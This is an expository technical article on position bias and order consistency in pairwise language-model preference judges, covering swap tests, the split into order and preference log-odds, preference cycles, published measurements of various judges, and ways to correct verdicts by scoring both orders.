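# Position bias and order consistency in pairwise preference judges

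## Pairwise judges, preference cycles and why order should not matter

A pairwise judge is a model that takes a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Some developers prompt a general-purpose language model to do this, and others train a model on earlier comparisons. In *SCOPE* (2026), the judge receives a user's query and two candidate answers and returns a single token that names the winner. The token's probability indicates the strength of the preference, so 95% for the first response is a stronger preference than 55%.

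People used to do much of this comparing. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model labels the preference data instead, by ranking candidate answers. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out that this makes annotation much cheaper but introduces the model's own biases, including position bias. Pairwise judges also evaluate models. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a common test of chat models, a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and the model's grade is its win rate. A judge can also supply the reward during training. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) sample two responses to a prompt, compute the probability that the first is better, and use that probability to reinforce the language model.

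A pairwise prompt has to put one of the two responses first. Swapping them doesn't change the question, so the same text should win in either order, but often it doesn't. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that 25.3% of verdicts failed to reverse with them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and 76.2% for the much weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct.

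A pairwise judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a preference cycle, and it is called strict if none of the three comparisons is a tie. The cycle may reflect something real about the three responses, or it may result from which response the judge read first in each comparison.

### One score each, or both responses at once

The older way to model preferences avoids both problems. A reward model reads one response at a time and gives it a single number, r, much as the Elo system gives each chess player a rating. The Bradley-Terry model then turns two such numbers into a probability:

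P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(a) = 1.2 and r(b) = 0.2, the difference is 1.0 and a wins with probability 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to every score does not change it.

The model computes r(a) without b in its input, so neither response has a position that could bias its score. Swapping the two responses turns r(a) − r(b) into r(b) − r(a), and since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), P(a over b) = 1 − P(b over a). This property is called antisymmetry. Preference cycles cannot occur either. If A beats B and B beats C, then r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so C cannot beat A.

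Separate scoring also has a drawback, because two responses can get the same score. *J1* (2025) trained judges of both types. It reduced the share of ties for separate scoring to 9%, while its best pairwise judge still changed its verdict on up to 20% of pairs when the responses switched places.

A joint-input model reads both responses in a single input. PairRM, an early example from 2023, joins the prompt, the first response and the second response with special separator tokens, and a classifier on the last token predicts the winner. The preference model of Munos and colleagues, from the same year, compares summaries. Its prompt casts the model as an expert rater, shows a text with "Summary 1" and "Summary 2", and asks for a 1 or a 2. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes both designs and explains why order affects the result. These language models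 encode the position of every token, and each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the second response is processed in light of the first but not the reverse. Developers usually shuffle the order of the responses in the training data, which helps, though Zhang and colleagues call the output "still highly asymmetric".

Such a model's answer for (A, B) does not constrain its answer for (B, A), which makes position bias possible. Its answers for A against B and B against C also do not constrain its answer for A against C, which makes cycles possible. A designer can rule out one of these problems without ruling out the other. For example, some embedding models have an antisymmetric score but can still represent a cycle.

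Joint reading also takes more compute. To compare 20 responses, a reward model computes 20 scores, while a joint-input model processes 190 pairs, or 380 inputs if it reads each pair in both orders.

### Why some researchers want cycles

These points favor separate scoring. The argument against it is that some preferences are cyclic, and a single score cannot represent them. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock, so we cannot give the three options scores that match all three results.

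For responses to a prompt, cycles can arise, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts it, when "different attributes dominate different comparisons". Take three responses with marks on three criteria:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

A judge that goes by the majority of criteria prefers A to B (accuracy and brevity), B to C (clarity and brevity), and C to A (accuracy and clarity). The marks come from Munos and colleagues, who use three people instead of three criteria. Each person's ranking is consistent, yet a randomly chosen person prefers A to B with probability 2/3, and likewise B to C and C to A. In social choice theory this is called the Condorcet paradox. It matters for alignment because preference data usually pool the judgments of many annotators, so the pooled preferences can form a cycle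 even if no single annotator's do. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals have circular preferences, but the argument does not depend on the answer.

The cycle in the criteria version depends on judging each pair by the number of criteria won. Every response's marks add up to 15, so a judge that weighed how much better each response was would call it a three-way tie. Someone who thinks counting criteria is a poor rule can reasonably see the cycle as a defect in the judge. The version with three people is harder to dismiss, because there is no agreed way to add one person's marks to another's.

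A developer can still fit Bradley-Terry scores to cyclic preferences, but Munos and colleagues prove that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry form, the best-fitting scores depend on the mix of responses in the training data. For example, if half the moves in a rock-paper-scissors data set are rock and a quarter each are paper and scissors, paper wins most often and gets the highest score only because rock is common. A policy trained against those scores would always play paper.

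They instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time. In their example, a population consists of three nearly equal groups whose pooled preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximises the fitted score gives the same response every time, and a tiny shift in the sizes of the groups can change which response that is. The equilibrium policy mixes the three responses in nearly equal shares and barely changes when the group sizes shift.

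The practical evidence that allowing cycles helps is weaker than the theory. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against an embedding model that permits cycles and got a length-controlled win rate (adjusted for answer length) of 56.51% on AlpacaEval 2.0. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the same data gave 41.92%. The gap is large, but their method also normalises each dimension of preference separately and adds a monitor against reward hacking, so the gain may not come from cycles. With two older training methods in the same paper, replacing Bradley-Terry with the embedding model lowered the length-controlled win rate in all four comparisons, while the raw win rate rose and the answers got longer.

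### Splitting a verdict into order and preference

To keep order and preference apart it helps to work in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.0 at about 88% and −2.0 at about 12%. Let f(a,b) be the log-odds that the judge picks a when a comes first. Then f(b,a) is the log-odds that it picks b when b comes first. Two combinations of these numbers do most of the work in what follows:

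order part: o = [f(a,b) + f(b,a)] / 2

preference part: d = [f(a,b) − f(b,a)] / 2

The judge's outputs for the two orders are f(a,b) = o + d and f(b,a) = o − d, so swapping the responses changes the sign of d but leaves o the same. A positive o means the judge favours the first slot, and a negative o means it favours the second. A positive d means it favours response a. f is antisymmetric when o = 0.

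For example, a judge with f(a,b) = 2.0 and f(b,a) = 1.0 picks a with probability 0.88 when a comes first, and b with probability 0.73 when b comes first. The order part is (2.0 + 1.0)/2 = 1.5 and the preference part is (2.0 − 1.0)/2 = 0.5. The judge favours the first response in both orders, but it also leans towards a, since a gets a higher probability in the first slot than b does. If only the winners were recorded, the judge would appear to have a position bias and no preference between a and b.

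The winner changes with the order exactly when |o| is larger than |d|. The same order part can therefore change the winner of a close pair but not of a lopsided one. For example, with o = 1.5, a pair with d = 3 gets the same winner in both orders.

Separating the order effect from the preference predates language-model judges. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, did this for paid human workers. They averaged the two orders to isolate a symmetric part that "captures the position bias", and treated a large value as a sign of a careless worker. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, give each language-model judge a Bradley-Terry model with one extra constant, which they add when the response comes first and subtract when it comes second. They trace this method to Davidson and Beaver (1977). In the notation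 here, their model makes o the same for every pair and d a difference of scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) lets the order term vary from prompt to prompt. The definition of o above is even less restrictive, allowing a different value for every pair.

Position affects some judges much more than others. *BayesJudge* (2026) fits one position coefficient per judge on a set of text summaries and gets −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, where negative values mean a pull towards the second slot. The split also works roughly for judges that give verdicts without probabilities. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) codes five verdicts from "A much better" (+2) to "B much better" (−2) and applies the same two formulas to 500 candidate answers per judge, each compared with a fixed reference answer. Its DeepSeek judge preferred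 the reference answer by an average of 0.52 of a step and the second slot by 0.33. Unlike log-odds, though, this scale is capped at 2 in either direction, so a judge that already says "much better" cannot show a further push from position, and the split can be distorted near the ends.

### Splitting the preference part again

A second split concerns d alone:

d(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + c(a,b)

The scores r are those whose differences best fit d by least squares, and c is the cyclic remainder. When every pair in a set has been compared, r(a) is the average of d(a, ·) over the whole set, with d(a, a) = 0. The method goes back to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which split pairwise comparisons into cyclic parts and a part that yields a global ranking.

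Suppose the judge's probabilities for the three responses in the table match the share of criteria won. The judge then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 2/3 each, which gives a d of about 0.69 for each pair. Every response is 0.69 ahead of one rival and 0.69 behind the other, so its average is zero. All three scores are therefore equal and c is 0.69 on every pair, which makes this a pure cycle.

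Most real cases would be mixtures, and a non-zero c does not always mean that there is a cycle. For example, suppose d(A,B) = 1.5, d(B,C) = 1.2 and d(A,C) = 1.5. If scores alone determined the preferences, d(A,C) would be 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7. It is 1.2 lower, and least squares spreads this difference evenly over the three steps of the loop from A to B to C and back to A, so c is 0.4. A still beats B and C, and B still beats C, so there is no cycle. The preference part contains a strict cycle only when c is large enough to overturn every score gap that runs against it.

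*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that any preference score splits uniquely into a transitive component and a cyclic one. The theorem assumes antisymmetry, as does the Nash equilibrium of Munos and colleagues, whose game needs the two sides' chances of winning to add up to 1. A joint-input judge may not satisfy this assumption. With o = 1.5 and two equally good responses, each response has an 82% chance of winning when it comes first, so these two chances add up to 1.64. Applying these results to such a judge requires first removing o.

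Raw verdicts include the order effect o, because a verdict depends only on the sign of f = o + d. When a judge reports that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the cycle may come from d, if its cyclic remainder outweighs the scores, or from o, if the winner happened to come first in each of the three comparisons. The three verdicts are the same in either case, so we need measurements to determine which part produced them, and how often.

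## Measuring position bias with swapped pairs

The standard way to measure position bias is the swap test. A judge compares the same two responses twice, once in each order, and the evaluator checks whether the same response wins both times. Everything except the order has to stay fixed: the model version, the prompt wording, the allowed verdicts, and the decoding settings, especially temperature, which controls how random the output is. The evaluator also repeats each order several times, with caching turned off so that the software doesn't return a stored verdict. For every call, the evaluator has to log both the response that won and the slot it was in.

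The log should also include failed calls. In *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024), the judge Gemini-1.5-flash gave no usable verdict in 96% of its calls on one benchmark. Its position consistency of 92% was the highest in the paper's pairwise results, but that figure is meaningless because it came from the few remaining calls.

Three measures summarise a swap test. Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the same response wins in both orders. Flip direction is the number of order-sensitive pairs in which the judge picks the first slot both times, and the number in which it picks the second. Repeat stability is how often the judge gives the same verdict when given the identical prompt again.

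### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses in both orders and never declares a tie. The same response wins both times in 70 pairs, so position consistency is 70%. In the other 30 pairs, the preferred response flips when the order is swapped. The first slot wins both times in 24 of these and the second slot in 6, so 80% of the flips favour the first slot. If each flip were equally likely to favour either slot, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 700 tests, so the judge very probably favours the first slot.

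Counting calls instead of pairs can make the judge's inconsistency look mild. Each consistent pair gives one win to each slot, so the 70 consistent pairs contribute 70 wins for the first slot. The 24 pairs in which the first slot won both calls add another 48. The first slot therefore wins 118 of 200 calls, or 59%, even though the judge changes its verdict on 30% of the pairs. If the 30 flips had split 15 and 15, the first slot would have won exactly 50% of the calls, with the same 30% of pairs flipping.

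The first slot's share of calls is 50% plus half the difference between the percentage of pairs where the first slot wins in both orders and the percentage where the second slot does, here 50 + (24 − 6)/2 = 59%. A 59% share therefore implies that at least 18% of pairs are order-sensitive, but the true figure could be much higher.

Repeats are necessary because a judge can be inconsistent without any position bias. A judge that tosses a coin for every verdict picks the same response in both orders half the time, so its position consistency is 50%. The rest of its pairs split evenly between the slots. A more realistic judge might have firm views on 40 pairs and toss a coin on the other 60, which are too close for it to call. It would agree with itself on the 40 firm pairs and, by luck, on 30 of the others:

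| Judge | Same response wins | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice | First slot's share of calls | Two identical calls agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to the first slot | 70 | 24 | 6 | 59% | almost always |
| Pulled to either slot, depending on the pair | 70 | 15 | 15 | 50% | almost always |
| Tosses a coin on 60 pairs | 70 | 15 | 15 | 50% | 70% of the time |
| Tosses a coin on every pair | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% of the time |

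The second and third rows have the same swap results, but the judges are very different. In the second row, the order part o is large, positive on some pairs and negative on others, and the verdicts are reproducible. In the third row, order has no effect. Only the last column distinguishes the two judges, so the useful comparison is between how often verdicts change when the order is swapped and how often they change when the same prompt is repeated in the same order.

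Judging each pair once in each order can still settle extreme cases. Random choice alone cannot push position consistency below 50%, so noise can't fully explain why 76.2% of Llama3-8B-Instruct's verdicts don't reverse when the answers are swapped. The 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite could in principle come from position bias, noise or both.

### From MT-Bench to studies with repeats

Swap tests of language-model judges go back at least to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues used position consistency to check the models that graded answers to MT-Bench, their new set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. That same year, Peiyi Wang and colleagues catalogued the biases of such judges and proposed judging in both orders as a remedy. Yagubyan (2026) points out in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that Wang's group ran each condition only once, so random variation could account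 for some of the inconsistency.

Shi and colleagues tried to rule this out. They tested 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families on two benchmarks, showing each judge every pair of answers in both orders. On MT-Bench, the judges compared the answers of 30 models with those of one fixed model, Vicuna-13B, for a total of 2,400 pairs. On DevBench, a software-development benchmark, they compared the answers of 10 models with human answers, for another 1,120 pairs. For a sample of the pairs, each judge read the same prompt three times at temperature 1. Shi and colleagues report over 150,000 judgments in one place and over 100,000 in another. The design they describe comes to about 120,000.

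Their repeat stability is the average share of the most common verdict over the three repeats. With two possible verdicts, the lowest expected stability is 0.75, because three coin tosses all match a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The rate at which two identical calls disagree is more useful, and it equals twice the shortfall from 1. A stability of 0.95 therefore means that about 10% of pairs would change winner between two calls without any swap.

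For the direction of the flips, Shi and colleagues use a score that runs from −1 (the first slot always wins) to 1 (the second slot always wins). Their formula multiplies counts by rates and then rescales the result, but it simplifies to the second-slot flips minus the first-slot flips, divided by the number of pairs. The judge in the worked example would get (6 − 24)/100 = −0.18. It is therefore possible to work backwards from the published scores to the flips in each direction. For five of the judges on MT-Bench, and assuming they could not declare ties, this gives:

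| Judge | Repeat stability | Identical calls disagree | Winner changes after a swap | First slot wins twice | Second slot wins twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 6% | 18% | 8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | about 0% | 24% | 18% | 6% |
| o1-mini | 0.90 | 20% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.96 | 8% | 30% | 12% | 18% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.95 | 10% | 30% | 4% | 26% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus both have 70% position consistency and almost the same stability when a prompt is repeated. But when swapping the answers changes the verdict, Claude-3-Opus favors the second slot by more than six to one, while GPT-3.5-Turbo is much closer to even. GPT-4o and o1-mini also have equal consistency, each giving inconsistent verdicts on 24% of swapped pairs. GPT-4o almost never changes its verdict on an identical prompt, so its inconsistency must come from the order. For o1-mini, noise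 alone could produce 20 of the 24 percentage points.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not random variation. That seems right for most of their judges, but cases like o1-mini show why stability has to be compared with consistency and not just checked against a threshold. The stability sample was also fairly small, with three questions per task and four of the answering models, so differences of a few points in stability mean little.

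Claude-3-Haiku on DevBench gave the most lopsided result. Its position consistency was 23% and its direction score was 0.75, so it chose the response in the second slot in both orderings for roughly three quarters of all pairs, and almost never chose the first slot in both. Its repeat stability was 0.90, so it would have looked dependable to someone who ran it several times on only one ordering.

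### Reproducible but biased judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, looked for newer models that combine high repeat reliability with strong position bias. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 judges from nine providers at temperature 0 and measured position bias on MT-Bench's 2,391 human-labelled comparisons. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and its bias was the distance between one slot's share of wins and 50%. They had predicted that at least one judge would have a repeat reliability above 0.95 and a position bias above 0.10. Two judges did, Qwen 3 8B (with a bias of 0.192) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125).

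Ignoring ties, a bias of 0.192 means that the favoured slot wins 69% of calls, so at least 38% of the pairs must be order-sensitive. At the other end, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.002, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 both scored 0.004. These low scores show only that net bias is small, since the judge with flips split 15 and 15 would score exactly 0. Because the measure is an absolute value, it also doesn't show which slot a judge favours, and correcting for the bias requires that information.

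Agreement with human labels doesn't reveal position bias either. Norman and colleagues report how well each judge matches the human labels, corrected for chance agreement. On MT-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro score almost the same (0.437 and 0.447), although Flash has about 60 times the position bias of Pro. DeepSeek V3.2 has the third-best agreement of the 21 judges but also the third-worst position bias.

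Yagubyan used far fewer pairs but repeated each comparison many more times. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict for the pair. These rates varied widely between pairs. For each judge, more than 20% of verdicts differed from the majority on 8 of the 29 pairs, while all 50 verdicts agreed on 8 pairs for one judge and 10 for the other.

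In this study, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time. It took 3 repeats to reach 90% agreement and 11 to reach 95%. For the 15 least stable pairs, it took 15 repeats to reach 90%.

Yagubyan's experiment is less useful for measuring position bias because it shuffled the order between repeats, so the dissenting verdicts mix order effects with noise. At temperature 0 the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%, and Yagubyan attributes the remaining dissent to small numerical variations in the provider's systems. If the order was also shuffled in those runs, position could explain some of that dissent. A deterministic judge whose verdict depended entirely on the order would split about evenly over shuffled repeats, and one pair did reach 50% for GPT-4.1-mini.

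Yagubyan also reports that "A", described as the first response, won the majority on 21 of the 29 pairs for GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.024) and on 17 for GPT-4.1-mini. But A is also the label for the answers GPT-4o-mini wrote, while GPT-4o wrote the others. Yagubyan acknowledges that a preference for its own family's answers might explain part of GPT-4o-mini's result. If the order really was random, a majority for one response over 50 repeats is better evidence of a preference for that response than for a slot, which is why it helps to log both the winning response and its slot.

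### What happens when the order is fixed

Many benchmarks label the better response, so a simpler check is to measure the judge's accuracy with the responses in their original order, reversed, and shuffled. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* for their own judge, Rubric-ARM, and four others. Rubric-ARM writes a list of criteria for the prompt, then judges both responses against it.

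RRM-7B, a judge that reasons at length before giving its verdict, showed the largest effect. On PPE-IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions, its accuracy was 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, so its verdict must have changed on at least 46% of the pairs. With the order shuffled, accuracy was 51.0%. On IFBench, a second instruction-following benchmark, the corresponding accuracies were 30.2%, 74.2% and 53.2%.

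RRM-7B had a strong and quite predictable position bias, but shuffling averaged it out, so the shuffled results alone made the model look as if it were guessing. Shuffling protects a benchmark's average from position bias but doesn't remove the bias from any individual verdict.

A fixed order is worse because it can make a biased judge look accurate. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, originally listed the preferred response first in every pair. A judge that always chose the first response would have scored 100%. They randomised the order of each pair before using the benchmark.

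Averaged over six benchmarks, the gap between a judge's highest and lowest accuracy across the three settings (the two fixed orders and the shuffled one) was 22.1 points for RRM-7B, 1.3 for Rubric-ARM, and 4.6 and 6.2 for two versions of another reasoning judge, RM-R1-7B. These results come from the developers' own tests of their method against its rivals, so an independent replication would be welcome. Accuracy also captures only the net effect of order. One version of RM-R1-7B scored 57.1% and 56.3% on FollowBench in the two orders, but a judge could get the same scores while reversing its verdict on a large share of pairs, if it did so about equally often in each direction.

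### The quality gap

A pair flips only when its order part outweighs its preference part, so a judge's score on a swap test depends on how many close pairs the data set contains. Suppose a judge's order part is o = 0.5 on every pair. If 10% of the pairs in a data set have a preference part smaller than 0.5 in size, the judge's position consistency is 90%. On a data set where 40% of pairs are that close, the same judge scores 60%. Scores from different data sets are therefore hard to compare.

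As expected, Shi and colleagues found that position consistency rose as an answering model's win rate against the baseline got further from 50%, for every judge and on both benchmarks. The direction of the flips also tended to even out as this gap from 50% grew, but less reliably. It stayed fairly close to even at every gap for the GPT judges, but clearly depended on the gap for the Claude judges and the Gemini Pro models.

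However, some of the relationship between the quality gap and consistency comes from how Shi and colleagues measure the gap. They compute the win rate by counting an inconsistent pair as half a win for each side. Every inconsistent pair therefore pulls the rate towards 50%, and a model can only reach a win rate of 90% if at least 80% of its pairs are consistent. They chose this method because a win rate based only on consistent pairs would throw out the close pairs they wanted to study. A cleaner test would take the quality gap from human ratings, or at least from a different judge.

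Peiyi Wang and colleagues also found in 2023 that verdicts from the two orders conflicted less often as the gap between the responses' scores widened. Yagubyan chose competitive pairs, whose two sides averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately, and found that over a quarter of them were unstable. Both findings call for some caution because the scores came from language models. Together with the arithmetic of o and d, they still make the direction of the effect hard to doubt, though its size is less certain.

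On more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons, at least 12 of Shi and colleagues' 15 judges agreed, so much of the benchmark consists of fairly easy pairs. A developer who compares two versions of the same model, or two samples from it during training, will usually have closer pairs and should expect more flips than the judge's MT-Bench result suggests.

### The judge and the task

Weak judges tend to be more sensitive to order, but capability doesn't reliably predict how biased a particular model will be. In Shi and colleagues' tests on DevBench, position consistency was 47% for Llama-3.1-8B and 89% for Llama-3.3-70B. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was also the most biased of the 21 judges Norman and colleagues tested. But GPT-5.4 had the fourth-highest bias, at 0.083, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini had a bias of 0.013.

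The task can change the direction of the bias as well as its size. Claude-3.5-Sonnet was almost perfectly balanced on MT-Bench, with a direction score of 0.01, but leaned towards the second slot on DevBench, with 0.22. GPT-4 went from 0.02 to −0.13, a lean towards the first slot. In a regression by Shi and colleagues, the judge's model family, the model that wrote the answer and the task category all helped to predict consistency and direction. The length of the text hardly mattered. Answer length helped slightly to predict the direction of the flips, but not consistency.

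Dissent rates varied by subject for both of Yagubyan's judges, but in different ways. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 39% on coding and 11% on reasoning, while GPT-4.1-mini's was 22% on coding and 32% on reasoning. Both stayed below 5% on knowledge questions and roleplay. With only two to four questions in each category, the differences between categories were not statistically significant for either judge, and the rates again combine noise with order effects. Still, these differences and the reversals in Shi and colleagues' data are a reason to run the swap test on the task at hand rather than rely on a published figure for the same model.

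### Prompt format and ties

Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of judge. Yagubyan had both judges evaluate ten pairs using two versions of the same instructions, one of which asked for a step-by-step evaluation. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 judge-pair combinations. Swap test results therefore apply to the model and prompt together, and the evaluator has to repeat the test after rewriting the prompt.

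Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared formats more systematically, with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B as judges. Depending on the run, the judge either scored each response or only named the better one. The researchers used the judge's probabilities to place each verdict on a scale, then took the gap between the results from the two orders. The published figures fit a scale from 0 to 1, where a gap of 1 is a complete reversal. Unlike a count of flips, this measure includes order effects too small to change the winner.

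Scoring was clearly better for Llama. With brief reasoning before the verdict, its average gap on RewardBench was 0.20 when it scored both responses from 1 to 9 and 0.36 when it picked a winner. For GPT-4o, the format made almost no difference (0.090 and 0.086). Wang and colleagues suggest that writing down two scores works as an intermediate reasoning step, which a weaker judge needs more. The pairwise prompts they print tell the judge not to let the order of the responses influence its decision, but evidently that instruction isn't enough to prevent position bias.

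Allowing ties lets a judge avoid choosing between responses it can't separate, but it left GPT-4o's average gap almost unchanged and roughly doubled Llama's. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's gap was 0.086 without a tie option and 0.085 with one. Llama's rose from 0.36 to 0.68 on RewardBench and from 0.31 to 0.62 on MT-Bench. Offering five options (much better, better, tie, worse, much worse) gave Llama gaps between those with and without a tie option, and raised GPT-4o's gap to 0.14.

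Shi and colleagues' data can't settle whether allowing ties affects consistency. Of their 14 judges other than Gemini-1.5-flash, 10 were more consistent on DevBench than on MT-Bench. They describe the experiment as allowing ties only on DevBench, but in an appendix the tie option is on MT-Bench instead. The two benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

Ties also complicate the metrics. If a judge prefers response a in one order and declares a tie in the other, its verdict has changed even though it never preferred the other response. Shi and colleagues count a pair as consistent if the judge declares a tie in both orders. A judge could therefore score 100% by calling every pair a tie, so the tie rate should be reported with the consistency figure.

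### Reasoning before the verdict

The evidence is mixed on whether writing out its reasoning makes a judge less dependent on order. The answer depends on whether small or large order effects matter more.

Wang and colleagues tested two judges on two benchmarks in five formats, each with and without a short explanation before the verdict. The explanation increased the average gap between the two orders in 13 of these 20 comparisons and reduced it in 7. It increased the average squared gap, which gives large reversals more weight, in all 20.

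This appears to happen because reasoning makes the judge more certain. Once it has written an argument for one response, it puts nearly all its probability on that response. When GPT-4o picked winners on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it.

This affects position bias differently in lopsided and close pairs. In a lopsided pair, the judge's probability of choosing response a without reasoning might be 90% in one order and 75% in the other, a gap of 0.15. With reasoning, both probabilities rise to nearly 100% and the gap disappears. In a close pair, the probabilities might be 60% and 45%, which is also a gap of 0.15, but reasoning pushes the first to 100% and the second to 0%, so the gap becomes 1. With six lopsided pairs for every close one, the average gap barely changes, from 0.15 to 0.14, while the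 average squared gap rises from 0.02 to 0.14. GPT-4o's results on RewardBench are similar. Its average gap was 0.087 without reasoning and 0.086 with it, while its average squared gap rose from 0.037 to 0.083.

Reasoning can replace many small order effects with fewer complete reversals. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation per order, always choosing the most likely wording. Averaging over several different explanations might make the reversals less extreme, but they did not test this.

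Some of their other results favour reasoning. When GPT-4o ranked seven responses at once, a response's position in the prompt correlated less with its rank if the judge first wrote out its verdict on every pair (0.092 against 0.118 on one data set). The authors take this as a sign that intermediate steps can help when the judging task is hard.

Position bias also varies among models trained to reason at length. Norman and colleagues predicted that three of them, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, would all have a position bias below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. They nevertheless describe reasoning and frontier models as generally less biased, which is hard to reconcile with the other two models' scores, the third- and fourth-highest of the 21. RRM-7B, with its 46-point swing, is also a reasoning judge. The two rubric-based judges that Xu and colleagues tested also write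 text before deciding, and they were the steadiest of the five. However, Rubric-ARM's training included shuffled response orders, so its written criteria may not explain its steadiness.

Reasoning also affected accuracy in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but in opposite directions for the two judges. When they picked a winner between two responses on RewardBench, with the two orders averaged, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% and lowered GPT-4o's from 90.5% to 88.6%. Reasoning made severe reversals more common for both judges, so leaving it out improved GPT-4o, the stronger judge, on both measures, but made Llama less accurate.

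## Correcting verdicts by scoring both orders

An evaluator can correct for position bias without changing the judge, by choosing which orders to show it and how to combine its answers. Take again the judge with f(a,b) = 2.0 and f(b,a) = 1.0, whose order part o is 1.5 and whose preference part d is 0.5. It picks the first response in both orders but leans towards a. The usual rules treat this pair quite differently:

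| Rule | Calls per pair | Result for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an order at random and call once | 1 | whichever response comes first |
| Average the two probabilities | 2 | a, at 0.575 |
| Average the two log-odds | 2 | a, at 0.622 |
| Count a conflict as a tie | 2 | tie |
| Discard conflicts | 2 | no verdict |
| Repeat both orders until one response leads | 2 or more | usually a, but a tie at low temperature |

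Every row of the table except the last assumes that the judge reports its more likely verdict. The last row repeats calls, which would be pointless if the verdict never varied.

### One call in a random order

The correction that takes the least compute is to randomize the order of the two responses in each pair and judge the pair once. Position bias then balances out over many pairs, as it does in a shuffled benchmark, but each verdict is still as biased as before.

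In the example, response a wins if the coin puts it first and loses otherwise, but the record doesn't show that the coin decided the result. This matters when someone uses the verdicts individually, either as training labels or to check three responses for a preference cycle, for instance.

The coin flips also add noise. If 30 of 100 pairs are order-sensitive, coin flips determine all 30 verdicts, which alone gives the win rate a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points. With 1,000 pairs and the same share of order-sensitive ones, this falls to 0.9 points.

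Position bias also pulls the average win rate towards 50%. Suppose a new model beats an old one in both orders on 50 of 100 pairs and loses in both orders on 20. The verdict on the other 30 depends on the order, but the judge prefers the new model overall (d > 0) on 24 of them. With a random order for each pair, the new model wins half of those 30 on average, which gives it a win rate of 65%, although the judge prefers it on 74 pairs.

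### Averaging the two orders

With both calls in hand, the evaluator can average the judge's probabilities or its log-odds. When b comes first, the judge picks a with log-odds −f(b,a) = −1.0, or a probability of 0.269. The two averages are:

probabilities: [σ(2.0) + σ(−1.0)] / 2 = (0.881 + 0.269) / 2 = 0.575

log-odds: σ([2.0 − 1.0] / 2) = σ(0.5) = 0.622

Averaging the log-odds from the two orders and converting the result back to a probability gives σ(d), which no longer contains the order effect o. Averaging the probabilities instead gives [σ(d + o) + σ(d − o)] / 2, which still contains o. A developer can also build the subtraction of the order effect into the judge itself.

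For a single pair, the two averages always give the same winner. If d = 0, the probability average is [σ(o) + σ(−o)] / 2, which equals 0.5 because σ(−o) = 1 − σ(o). Since σ increases with its input, the probability average, like σ(d), is above 0.5 when d is positive and below 0.5 when d is negative.

Averaging probabilities changes only the strength of a preference. Cai and colleagues prove that it pulls every preference towards 50% whenever there is an order effect. With the preference d fixed at 0.5, the average falls from 0.622 with no order effect (o = 0) to 0.575 when o = 1.5 and 0.523 when o = 3.

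The best choice of average depends on its purpose. The probability average predicts how often a would win if the judge sampled its verdicts and saw the pair in a random order. The log-odds average estimates how strongly the judge would prefer a without position bias, assuming that position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

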